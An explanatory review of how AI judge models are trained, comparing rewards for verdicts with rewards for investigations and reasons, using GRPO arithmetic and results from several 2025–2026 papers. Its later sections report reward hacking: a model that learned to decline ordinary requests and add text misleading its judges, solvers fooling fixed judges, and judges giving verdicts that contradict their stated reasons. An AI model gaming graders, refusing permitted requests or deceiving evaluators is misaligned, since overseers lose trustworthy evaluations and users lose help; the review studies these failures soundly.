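# Rewarding the Investigation or the Verdict When Training AI Judges

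## What an AI judge does and what its training can reward

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of another model. The judge's final decision, called the verdict, can be a score, a preferred answer, or a choice to accept or reject the output. Developers use judges because human grading is slow, expensive and sometimes inconsistent, and because many tasks have no answer key.

An AI judge might have to decide whether a computer program solves a competition problem, given the problem statement and the code. It can read the code and accept it because the style is clean and the method familiar. It can also write some awkward inputs, run the program on them and check the output, which takes longer and uses more computing.

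Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, tried both on 900 programs that people and language models had written for the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. One program in three was correct. A mid-sized model that could only read the code gave the right verdict on 66% of the programs for easier problems and 65% for harder ones, which is no better than rejecting every program. When the same model could run code, it reached 86% on the easier problems and stayed at 65% on the harder ones. After training with a reward that depended heavily on finding an input that breaks a faulty program, it reached 94% and 85%.

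The untrained model's verdicts were right 65% of the time with or without tools, which is odd because tools gave it better grounds for some of its rejections. On the harder problems, it found inputs that broke 46% of the faulty programs when it had tools, and only 22% when it did not.

A judge's rationale is the set of reasons it writes down for its verdict. Its investigation is everything it does before the verdict, including choosing checks, searching, running tests and weighing the results. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only the verdict in one training run, the judge went from 4.9 tool calls per program to fewer than one. Rewarding the investigation may make the verdict more trustworthy, but it may also produce tests done for show, since a judge can earn that reward by running tests that no program would fail.

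### Judges that read and judges that look

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for judges. A judge can score models on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, so that people can compare them. It can pick the best of several answers that a system generates to one question. It can also provide the reward from which another model learns during training. Mistakes are most dangerous in training, because the model is scored by the same judge thousands of times and can drift towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

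Many judges only read what they are given and can't gather anything more. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this case as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work under review, C is the material supplied with it (instructions, a marking scheme, perhaps a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. Such a judge goes by what an earlier version of the survey calls "how correct a response looks".

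An agentic judge works in a loop. It picks an action, such as a web search or a test run, adds the result to what it has so far, and picks again, until at some step T it stops and gives its verdict. You et al. set two conditions for calling a judge agentic. At least one check must gather evidence, test a specific point or reconsider a judgement in light of another check, and the result must inform what follows. Asking a model the same question five times and taking a vote does not qualify.

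How much the loop helps depends on whether the deciding evidence is in the record or in the environment. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had judges assess 516 records of AI agents doing web research, managing files and databases, and editing office documents. If a record claims that the agent moved a file, for example, the judge can confirm it only by checking the folder. The researchers scored judges by F1, which combines the share of a judge's acceptances that are right with the share of good runs it accepts. With tools and access to the environment, the score of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and that of the open model deepseek-v3.2 rose from 64.5 to 77.3. The researchers chose tasks that require such checks, so the benchmark favours judges that can make them.

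On older benchmarks, where the judge compares two finished answers, the advantage of agentic judges is inconsistent. You et al. compared agentic judges with judges that reason only in text. The best agentic judge led by 83.7% to 73.9% on one benchmark and trailed by 66.7% to 67.7% on another, while most of the other agentic judges scored below the text-only group on both. The comparison is rough because the judges use different underlying models, but it does not support the idea that tools improve every verdict.

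### Four things a reward can pay for

The simplest thing to reward is the verdict. The trainer needs a reference label for each case and rewards the judge when its verdict matches the label. This is called a verdict reward, or outcome reward, and it is easy to compute wherever labels exist.

A trainer can also reward the rationale. In the programming case, this requires a person, a second model or a mechanical check to verify whether the bug the judge describes exists. Even a true rationale may have played no part in the verdict. A rationale's faithfulness is how closely it reflects what caused the verdict, and testing it requires separate experiments.

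Training can also reward the steps a judge takes to gather evidence, based on whether its search was relevant, its test ran, and the test exposed a fault. This is separate from rewarding the explanation, since a judge can gather evidence well and then explain it poorly, or write a good explanation of a bug it never looked for. Papers usually group rewards for reasons, steps and evidence as "process rewards", and the term "investigation reward" covers the same three.

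A judge also has to decide when to stop investigating, late enough that it isn't guessing but soon enough to be useful. Shi and colleagues found that judges did better as the limit on rounds of interaction went up, with the largest gains when the limit was low. Extra reasoning helped less reliably, with gpt-5-mini scoring 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. A trainer who wants to reward thoroughness therefore has to choose how to measure it, and length of reasoning looks like a bad measure.

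In practice, a single reward often combines several of these. The judge that Xu and colleagues trained alternates written reasoning, code and the code's output. It gets a reward of 1 for a right verdict if its answer follows the required format and its code runs without errors in at most three calls. A right verdict that breaks one of those conditions gets 0.1, and a wrong verdict gets 0. This is a gated reward, since meeting the format and code conditions counts only when the verdict is right. However, it rewards running code without errors, not running a test that could have changed the verdict.

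### How reinforcement learning uses the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something assigns the attempt a score, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score doesn't record why an attempt earned it, so the training treats attempts with the same score alike, even if they earned it for different reasons.

Deng and colleagues trained their judge with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024); Xu and colleagues used a variant. The model makes several attempts at the same case, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

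advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes everything in the attempt more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the judge makes four attempts at judging a faulty program. The table shows the advantages under a plain verdict reward and under an invented scheme that gives 1 for a right verdict backed by an input that breaks the program and 0.2 for a right verdict without one.

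| What the judge did | Verdict reward | Advantage | Reward with evidence | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, found a breaking input, rejected | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.70 |
| Glanced at the code, rejected | 1 | +1.00 | 0.2 | −0.24 |
| Read the code closely, accepted | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.73 |
| Ran two easy tests, accepted | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.73 |

The verdict reward reinforces the glance and the real test equally, and it discourages the fourth attempt's testing along with its wrong answer. It encourages testing only to the extent that testing produces more right verdicts over many cases, so if guessing does nearly as well, the pressure to test is weak. Under the second scheme, the lucky guess scores below the group's average of 0.3, so training discourages it even though its verdict was right.

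The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. If only one attempt in four had been right under the verdict reward, its advantage would have been +1.73 instead of +1.00. A judge's one lucky guess on a hard case is therefore reinforced especially strongly. If all four attempts earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the judge learns nothing from the group.

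*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores every step, normalises those scores across the group, and credits each piece of text with the sum of the scores from that point on. A sound test can then earn credit even if the attempt ends in the wrong verdict, provided there is a way to tell which tests were sound.

### Whose steps?

Researchers training models to solve mathematics problems had already distinguished outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final result, from process supervision, which gives feedback on each step.

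*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics. Models that learned from final answers and models that learned to imitate human solutions got about the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when human raters checked solutions that had reached the right answer, they found at least one wrong step in 12.4% of those from the best model trained on final answers alone, and in 3.8% of those from the best process-based method. These figures are rough, and the 12.4% could be anywhere from 2% to 23%, depending on whether an error counts when one rater sees it or only when both do.

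At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) studied harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps and used them to train a reward model, which scores solutions. When choosing among many candidate solutions, the model picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent exam questions, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Because the two models had been trained on different sets of solutions, the researchers repeated the comparison at small scale on identical data, and training on step labels again produced better results.

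Later researchers used such step-scoring models to train solvers. *VeriGate* (2026) recounts that the step scores help a solver learn which parts of its work mattered, but that a solver trained directly on them can also learn to exploit their flaws.

None of this supervised a judge's own work. In the study by Lightman and colleagues, the labelled steps were the solver's. The judge was the reward model trained on those labels, which gave each step a probability of being correct. It ran no checks, and nobody graded how it reached its scores. Supervising a judge's investigation means giving feedback on the judge's own searches, tests and inferences. These are harder to label than steps in algebra, which are either right or wrong, because a search that finds nothing may still have been the right one to make.

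The terms for reward models can hide the difference between what a judge does and what its training rewards. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) warns that "process-supervised reward model" describes how a reward model is built, and that its training data need not include step-by-step feedback. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that checks a solver's steps in its written reasoning but is rewarded only for judging the final outcome correctly. Its step checking improves as a by-product. So a judge that checks steps can be trained with a reward for its verdict alone. A trainer can also reward a judge for each test it runs, even if the judge gives only one overall verdict.

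### Three tests of a trustworthy verdict

A trustworthy judge should first of all be accurate on cases that its training did not include. Accuracy is informative only when those cases include both good and bad work, because a judge that rejects everything would score 100% on a collection of faulty programs. Deng and colleagues also tested their judges on such a collection. The untrained model was right on 87% to 88% of programs when it could only read them, but on only 67% to 72% when it had tools, even though with tools it found two to three times as many inputs that broke the programs.

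Evidence dependence is how much a verdict changes when its supporting evidence is removed and everything else is held fixed. Accuracy does not measure this. Suppose a judge runs a test, sees the program print 7 where the answer is 9, and rejects the program. If the judge rejects it just as firmly with that output deleted from the record, the test may not have affected the verdict, or it may have been one of several good reasons for it. A single unchanged verdict therefore proves little, and measuring evidence dependence takes many cases. The gain that Shi and colleagues found from tools is only indirect evidence of this dependence, because taking away the tools removes the whole investigation at once. You and colleagues warn that a verdict can look well supported even when the trail of evidence behind it is flawed.

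The hardest requirement for a judge is to remain reliable when another model trains to maximize its scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that judges with similar scores on a fixed test set had very different effects on the models that learned from them. A fixed test set contains the mistakes that models happen to make, but training rewards a model for finding mistakes that the judge will miss. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward this way, defeating the reward's purpose.

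Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, observed this on a small scale. Wang trained very small models on school mathematics with GRPO, using rewards from a fixed judge that read each solution without seeing the correct answer. In one pairing of solver and judge, the share of answers the judge accepted on unseen problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang rewarded the same solver for correct answers instead, its accuracy stayed near 32%. The solver had little room to improve under either reward, but the decline occurred when the judge supplied it. The errors the judge accepted were ordinary ones in fluent solutions. Even the strongest judge in the main set accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Across twelve pairings, more accurate judges were fooled less deeply, so accuracy does provide some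 protection.

Having the judge gather evidence may help more. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained Alibaba's models to build web pages and compared judges given only code and screenshots with one that had software click through the running page. Models trained with the code-and-screenshot judges learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. The interactive judge did not reward the extra length, and models trained with it scored higher on test tasks while their output stayed about the same length.

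## Rewarding only the verdict

Training a judge on verdicts alone requires many cases with known answers. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta built such a set for *J1* without human graders. For 5,000 mathematics problems, they paired a good solution with one that reached the wrong answer. For 17,000 ordinary chat requests, which have no answer key, they had a model distort each request and answer the distorted version, then labelled that answer worse than one to the original request. The chat labels are reliable only if answering a slightly different question produces a worse answer.

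The judge sees the request and both answers, writes out its reasoning, and names the better answer. Training uses GRPO and rewards only the verdict, giving 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.

### What the reward cannot tell apart

Let x be a case, y its label, v the judge's verdict, and z everything the judge writes or does before the verdict. The reward R is 1 when v = y and 0 otherwise. The expected reward on the case is

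E[R | x] = Σ P(z | x) · P(v = y | x, z) = P(v = y | x)

where the sum runs over every possible investigation z. The investigation drops out of the result, leaving only the probability of a right verdict. If two judges are equally likely to be right on each case, they earn the same on average, even if one runs tests and the other goes by the layout of the code. The reasoning can affect the reward only by changing the verdict, so rationales can get worse while verdicts improve.

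GRPO also provides no training signal when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, which happens more often as a judge gets more reliable. If a judge is right about a case with probability p, all G attempts will agree with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, that is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 66% when p is 0.95 and 92% when p is 0.99. The judge therefore learns less from cases it already gets right, whether by checking or by habit.

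*State2State* (2026) describes a common response called dynamic sampling, which comes from the GRPO variant DAPO and concentrates training on groups with mixed results. Xu and colleagues used DAPO for their code-running judge and filtered out cases where all attempts were right or all were wrong. This saves computing, but it doesn't correct a judge that is reliably right for a bad reason, because it filters out the cases where that happens.

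### A surface cue and a real inspection

Suppose a training set holds 100 programs, half of them correct. Tidy explanatory comments appear in 40 of the 50 correct programs and in 10 of the 50 faulty ones. One judge accepts every program with tidy comments, rejects the rest, and is right 80 times. Another judge runs mediocre tests and is also right 80 times, so both earn an average reward of 0.80.

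Now a developer uses each judge to train a model that writes programs. Adding comments is easy and pleases the first judge, so the model learns to comment everything. If half its programs are still correct, the first judge accepts them all and is right 50% of the time. The second judge stays at 80%, since comments don't change what a program prints. (The model might also learn to exploit gaps in the tests, so 80% is the favourable case.)

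| Judge | Right in training | Average reward | Right once every program has comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for comments | 80% | 0.80 | 50% |
| Runs mediocre tests | 80% | 0.80 | 80% |
| Runs good tests | 95% | 0.95 | 95% |

The last row shows how the verdict reward can favour inspection. Take a single judge that inspects in a share q of its attempts and relies on comments in the rest. If inspection is right with probability a, the average reward is

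0.80 + q(a − 0.80)

When a is 0.80, inspecting more often doesn't change the reward, so how often the judge ends up inspecting depends on where it started and on chance. When a is 0.95, every increase in q raises the reward. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, the good tests (a = 0.95) correct a wrong verdict from the cue on 19 programs in 100 and spoil a right one on 4. The mediocre tests (a = 0.80) correct 16 and spoil 16.

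Rewarding only the verdict trains a judge to investigate when investigating corrects clearly more verdicts than it makes wrong. The judge also has to try investigating occasionally, or training has nothing to reinforce, and any penalty for investigating raises the accuracy gain needed to make it worthwhile. If the gain is too small, the habit can disappear. This nearly happened when Deng and colleagues rewarded only the verdict and their judge almost stopped using its tools.

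The trainer can also change the cases so that comments are equally common in correct and faulty programs. The cue would then be right only half the time, and even the mediocre tests would beat it by 0.30. Changing the cases is often easier than improving the tests, provided the trainer knows what the cue is.

### What judges have learned from verdicts alone

Rewarding only the verdict works well on benchmarks. The training in *J1* raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 85.4% to 93.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of about 3,000 answer pairs. On JudgeBench, a harder set where a judge must be right with the answers in both orders, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 60.0%. A version of the same Llama model trained on 800,000 examples of a stronger model's reasoning scored 46.0% on JudgeBench. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried penalising wrong verdicts and rewarding correct formatting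 when training a smaller judge, but neither helped much.

Their trained judges outlined criteria, drafted their own reference answers and rechecked the answers they were judging. The reward did not depend directly on any of these habits, which may or may not be what improved the verdicts.

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a more detailed reward. Their judge scores each of two answers from 1 to 10, and its scores are compared with reference scores from GPT-4. It gets 2 points for ranking the answers in the same order as the reference and loses 1.5 for ranking them differently. It can get up to 1 more point for scores close to the reference scores, and another 0.2 if the gap between its two scores is at least as wide as the reference gap. The judge also gets points for format, but none for the quality of its reasoning.

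On a test with human labels, their 7-billion-parameter judge reached an F1 of 75.05, compared with 67.98 for the same starting model trained to imitate reference judgments. The advantage over imitation varied by topic, as expected from the example above. There was no advantage for office software, where about 7% of the cases needed reasoning, and a 4.5-point advantage for entertainment, where 29% did. There were only five topics, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

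Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding length. Adding a bonus of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens (word fragments) and a penalty for hitting the length limit lowered F1 from 75.05 to 71.34.

*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) found something similar. The researchers first taught their judges to imitate 707 judgments by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then trained them mainly on whether their verdicts were right. A Llama judge reached 80.8% on RewardBench with no starting examples, but only 78.7% with examples that included DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning. It reached 84.1% when the researchers cut the long reasoning from the examples and kept only the explanation at the end.

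Another version of *Think-J* used a second model to write the reasoning for a verdict the researchers gave it. When the judge was right, the second model argued for the wrong verdict, and training steered the judge away from that reasoning. When the judge was wrong, the second model argued for the right verdict, and the judge learned to imitate it. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 77.4% to 83.3%, though training directly on verdict rewards with GRPO took it to 85.3%. The method is useful for making training data, but it relies on a model being able to write reasons for whichever verdict it is given, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat a rationale as evidence.

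All of these judges only read, but Xu and colleagues tested whether a reward built around the verdict could teach a judge to run code. Giving an untrained Qwen model with 8 billion parameters a tool for running code raised its average accuracy on five sets of answer pairs only from 65.5% to 65.7%. After training, it reached 75.7% without any demonstrations from a stronger model. A version that started from such demonstrations reached 73.0%.

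The researchers also trained judges on the same data without code execution. The judges with code were better at assessing reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judges were slightly better on chat and safety. In one case, the task was to write a letter entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. The trained judge used code to count 58 and 60 Os in the two answers, found lower-case text in the second and chose the first. An untrained judge without code counted 23 and 20, then chose the second answer, saying it had more. More careful written reasoning would not have fixed that count. Running code changed the verdict, so a reward for the correct verdict could reinforce the use of code.

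However, this judge learned only partly on its own when to use the tool. For safety and general helpfulness cases, it could earn the full reward only if it ran no code, because the researchers had decided in advance that checking wasn't worthwhile there.

### When the order of the answers is the cue

Judges that compare two answers often favour one because of its position, so swapping the order can change which answer the judge prefers. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) treat such flips as a sign that the judge is guessing. They found more flips on reasoning tasks than on easier ones, even among judges trained with reinforcement learning.

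Plain GRPO can completely fail to correct a judge's reliance on some cues, such as the position of an answer. If a judge always chooses the first answer, every attempt in a group is right when the better answer comes first and wrong when it comes second. All the advantages are zero in both cases, so nothing discourages the habit.

The method in *J4R*, called Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), puts both orders into one group. The judge makes 16 attempts with the answers in one order and 16 with them swapped, and each attempt's advantage has two parts:

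advantage = (R − mean over both orders) / (standard deviation over both orders) + (R − mean within its own order) / (standard deviation within its own order)

For the judge that always chooses the first answer, the second part is still zero. Leaving aside a small reward for format, the first part is now +1 for the 16 right attempts and −1 for the 16 wrong ones. Training therefore pushes the judge to choose the first answer when it is better and to stop choosing it when it isn't, which the judge can do only by attending to the content.

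The 2025 version of *J4R* compares this with other ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter judge, using JudgeBench:

| Training | Right in both orders | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% |
| Plain GRPO | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| GRPO on both orders as separate cases, for twice as long | 51.7% | 77.7% |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 81.1% |

Both parts of the advantage are necessary. With only the first part, the judge ended up at 49.1% and 69.4%, about where it started.

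Whitehouse and colleagues addressed the same problem by giving a reward of 1 only when the judge was right in both orders. On a large set of answer pairs, their 8-billion-parameter judge changed its preference 28.7% of the time when the answers were swapped, compared with 36.8% under the ordinary reward. Its accuracy in a single order, the usual measure, fell from 59.2% to 58.4%.

These methods reward only verdicts and format, but they stop judges from gaining reward through one bad shortcut. They can't do that for every shortcut. A judge that favours tidy comments would pass any swap test, since the comments move with the answer.

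### Using the judges to train other models

Most of these results come from fixed test sets. Liu and colleagues instead used judges to reward other models during training. Their "gold-standard" judge was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, whose scores from 0 to 9 they defined as correct. They trained smaller Qwen judges to predict those scores, then trained three other models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to earn high scores from the small judges. The gold-standard judge graded the results, so the researchers could see when a model scored well with its own judge but not with the gold-standard one.

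Some of the small judges gave a score directly, with no reasoning. Others reasoned first and learned by reinforcement learning alone, with the reward

R = 1 − (predicted score − gold-standard score)² / 81

and −1 for an invalid score. Predicting 7 when the gold-standard score is 9 earns about 0.95. A third kind first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then trained with the same reward. For these judges, the second stage mostly fixed formatting, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

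For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold-standard judge (100 is perfect agreement) and the gold-standard grades of the models trained against it.

| Small judge | Agreement | Models trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| The same, with marking criteria from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning, verdict reward only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
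| 4 billion parameters, imitated the gold-standard reasoning | 85.9 | High gold-standard scores |
| 8 billion parameters, imitated the gold-standard reasoning | 89.3 | High gold-standard scores |

Models trained with judges that did not reason eventually earned nearly perfect scores from their own judge while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. The reasoning judges trained only on verdicts had the same problem. The third and fourth rows offer the most telling comparison, because the judges' agreement differs by only a tenth of a point but the outcomes are opposite, at least by the gold-standard judge's grading.

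The researchers then read the successful models' outputs. A Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps before its scores rose sharply. It had learned to decline ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge about whether declining was right. It did this consistently in more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected. The gold-standard judge kept giving it high scores, even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target the trick.

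The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares models' answers, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's output to a baseline's about 90% of the time, which put this small model ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini. On the benchmark's harder prompts, it scored only 39.1%. Another Llama model, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, again by misleading the judge. The other two starting models did not reach the first Llama model's level on the benchmark, so discovering the trick was not inevitable.

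Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising the reasoning process can be critical. Their results fit that conclusion, but there is a less encouraging explanation. A judge that imitates the gold-standard judge's reasoning is close to a copy of it, so a model that learns to fool the copy has probably learned to fool the original too. The high scores in the last two rows are therefore weak evidence that those judges were more trustworthy. In the case the researchers examined most closely, the model scored well by deceiving the gold-standard judge.

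More reasoning helped the judges agree with the gold standard. When 8-billion-parameter judges imitated reasoning that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 respectively. Models trained against the briefest judge showed worse reward hacking than those trained against the middle one. This need not contradict the failed length bonus in *JudgeLRM*, which rewarded length itself. Here the longer reasoning came from a stronger judge using more reasoning effort on the same cases.

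## Rewarding reasons that match human reasons

Liu and colleagues got better results from judges trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, but such judges tend to miss what the stronger model misses. Human graders are another source of reasons, because they often write down why they preferred one answer to another. Training on verdicts alone ignores those explanations.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such explanations to train a judge called RationaleRM. The explanations came from HelpSteer3, a public collection of paired answers with expert graders' preferences and comments.

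### Turning an explanation into a score

A paragraph of comments is hard to compare with a judge's rationale, so the researchers had GPT-5 split the comments into single reasons. GPT-5 kept specific faults that it could trace to the answers and merged duplicates. It dropped vague remarks, such as one answer being better overall, and points on which the graders contradicted each other. The researchers checked 93 of the resulting lists by hand and found them faithful. Their test set has 1,000 cases with three to seven reasons each.

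The judge lists its own reasons too, most important first, before it gives its verdict. A second model then compares the two lists and scores each possible match from 0 (the judge missed the point, contradicted it or was too vague) to 1 (the judge made the same point with the same evidence). Each reason can belong to only one match, so a judge can't cover the whole human list with one broad complaint. Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovers:

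RC = (1/N) Σ Sₖ / Hₖ

Here N is the number of cases, Sₖ is the highest total score of any one-to-one matching for case k, and Hₖ is the number of human reasons for case k. In tests, every judge lists the same number of reasons, such as five, so that long lists have no advantage.

In one case, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips. The user asked for the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress and specified a "count limit 100". The graders preferred answer B and gave four reasons. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B.

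| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Matched | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Matched | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Matched | Missed |

The verdicts are equally good, but o3 scores 3/4 and o3-mini scores 0/4. o3-mini liked B's emoji and clear labels. It also criticised A for not mentioning the character limit, when the real problem was that A broke it. A's first advertisement has 95 characters without its hashtags and 119 with them, so a judge has to count to find the fault.

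Wang and colleagues tested 19 models this way, and even the best recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The researchers use "deceptive alignment" to describe a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the phrase usually describes a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later, but these experiments don't show any intent to deceive.

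### Combining the reasons with the verdict

For training, Wang and colleagues score the judge's list by average precision, a measure from research on search engines that gives more credit for putting the right items first:

AP = Σ P@k × hit(k) / H

The sum is over each position k in the judge's list, where hit(k) is 1 if the reason there matches a human reason and 0 otherwise. P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match, and H is the number of human reasons. Suppose a judge finds three of four human reasons. It scores (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75 if it lists them first, but (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36 if it puts two irrelevant reasons before them.

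The final reward is this score multiplied by the verdict reward, which makes it a gated reward. The table shows what GRPO would do with four invented attempts at the same case.

| Attempt | Verdict reward | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, three human reasons listed first | 1 | +0.58 | 0.75 | +1.53 |
| Right verdict, the same three after two others | 1 | +0.58 | 0.36 | +0.26 |
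| Right verdict, no human reasons | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.89 |
| Wrong verdict, three human reasons | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.89 |

The product can separate attempts even when they all reach the right verdict. But a right verdict with good reasons the graders didn't mention earns the same reward as a wrong verdict.

Average precision also has a loophole. Irrelevant reasons at the end of the list don't lower the score, so a judge can keep adding guesses in case one matches. Wang and colleagues fixed the length of the list in tests but not in training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a closely related method that scores the overlap by F1, which falls as irrelevant reasons are added.

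### What the combined reward changed

Wang and colleagues trained each of two Qwen models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, once with the verdict reward and once with the product, and kept the rest of the training the same. They tested the judges on JudgeBench and on RM-Bench, which measures whether a judge can detect subtle differences in content despite distracting differences in style.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
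|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | Verdict | 83.6% | 70.0% | 76.8% |
| 14 billion | Reasons × verdict | 86.7% | 79.1% | 82.9% |
| 30 billion | Verdict | 84.9% | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| 30 billion | Reasons × verdict | 87.1% | 82.0% | 84.6% |

The gains were uneven. On JudgeBench, the larger judge went from 76.2% to 95.2% on code and stayed at 82.1% on mathematics.

On HelpSteer3, rationale consistency was 0.25 before training. Training with the verdict reward lowered it to 0.21, while training with the product raised it to 0.37. The researchers also tested the judges on 207 creative writing cases with reasons from a different group of graders. Consistency on these cases was 0.24 before training, 0.17 with the verdict reward and 0.25 with the product. Outside the training domain, rewarding reasons mainly prevented a decline and improved on the untrained judge by only 0.014.

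The HelpSteer3 result may also overstate the improvement. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 918 of the 1,553 validation cases in its filtered version of the data were identical to training cases. If the rationale test contains similar duplicates, part of the improvement could come from memorization.

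Training also changed the kind of reasons the judges gave. Before training, 18% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other. The verdict reward raised this share to 62%, which suggests that the judge often picked a winner and then praised it. The product reward lowered the share to 0.05%, but this fall is less informative than the rise because GPT-5 had kept only faults in the human lists, so a judge could rarely earn reward by praising an answer.

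Wang and colleagues also used both versions of the 30-billion-parameter judge to train another model. On the hard prompts in Arena-Hard, that model's score rose from 12.6% to 19.1% with the verdict-only judge and to 21.2% with the other. The difference between the two judges is within the margins of error. On creative writing, the score rose from 41.1% to 62.0% with the verdict-only judge and to 69.1% with the other. This difference is well outside the margins, but creative writing is also where Liu and colleagues' models scored highest by misleading the benchmark's grader, so the result would be more convincing if human readers had confirmed it.

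### When only the reasons earn a reward

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge learned to exploit this reward, giving verdicts that contradicted the reasons it had just written. They mention this in a short note without numbers, so it isn't clear how often it happened. The finding is still one of the most important in the paper, because it shows that training can improve a judge's reasons without making its verdict follow from them.

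Multiplying by the verdict reward discourages such contradictions, since a judge that argues for the right answer and then picks the wrong one gets nothing. But this method scores the reasons and the verdict separately, so a judge could choose the winner using a shortcut, list the faults that people usually find in a losing answer, and still earn a high reward.

*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared adding the two rewards with multiplying them. Its judge lists the differences between two answers, turns the important ones into criteria, applies the criteria and gives a verdict. A large Qwen model wrote the reference differences without seeing the correct verdict, and the researchers discarded its work whenever it reached the wrong one. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge in several ways and measured how many of its right verdicts lacked matching reasons.

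| Training | Right verdicts without matching reasons | RM-Bench | Differences listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.5% | 73.5% | 3.2 |
| Then verdict reward | 21.6% | 71.8% | 2.5 |
| Then reasons + verdict | 10.2% | 74.0% | 3.8 |
| Then reasons × verdict, no cap on the number that count | 6.8% | 75.2% | 8.1 |
| Then reasons × verdict | 5.1% | 76.1% | 3.3 |

Adding the scores did worse than multiplying them, probably because a judge can then earn partial reward for plausible comments even when its verdict is wrong. Without a cap, the judge padded its list to 8.1 differences, so the loophole in average precision is a realistic worry. Letting one vague statement match several references raised the share of correct but unsupported verdicts from 5.1% to 9.4%.

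### Requiring both to pass

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter reward. A second model reads a reference explanation, identifies what decided the comparison, and checks whether the judge's rationale names it. The judge gets 1 if its rationale passes and its verdict is right, and 0 otherwise.

Before training, 40.0% of a 14-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had rationales that failed this check. The verdict reward raised the share to 46.9%, while R-Align lowered it to 29.2%. But rewarding only the verdict doesn't always make the reasons worse. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, it made little difference (45.8% before and 44.6% after), while R-Align lowered the share to 34.6%.

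The reference explanations are weaker than those in RationaleRM. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged the human graders' comments into one explanation. For the other data, it was given the correct label and told to justify it, using minor factors such as tone or formatting if it found no important difference. Some judges may therefore have earned rewards for matching a reason invented to fit the label.

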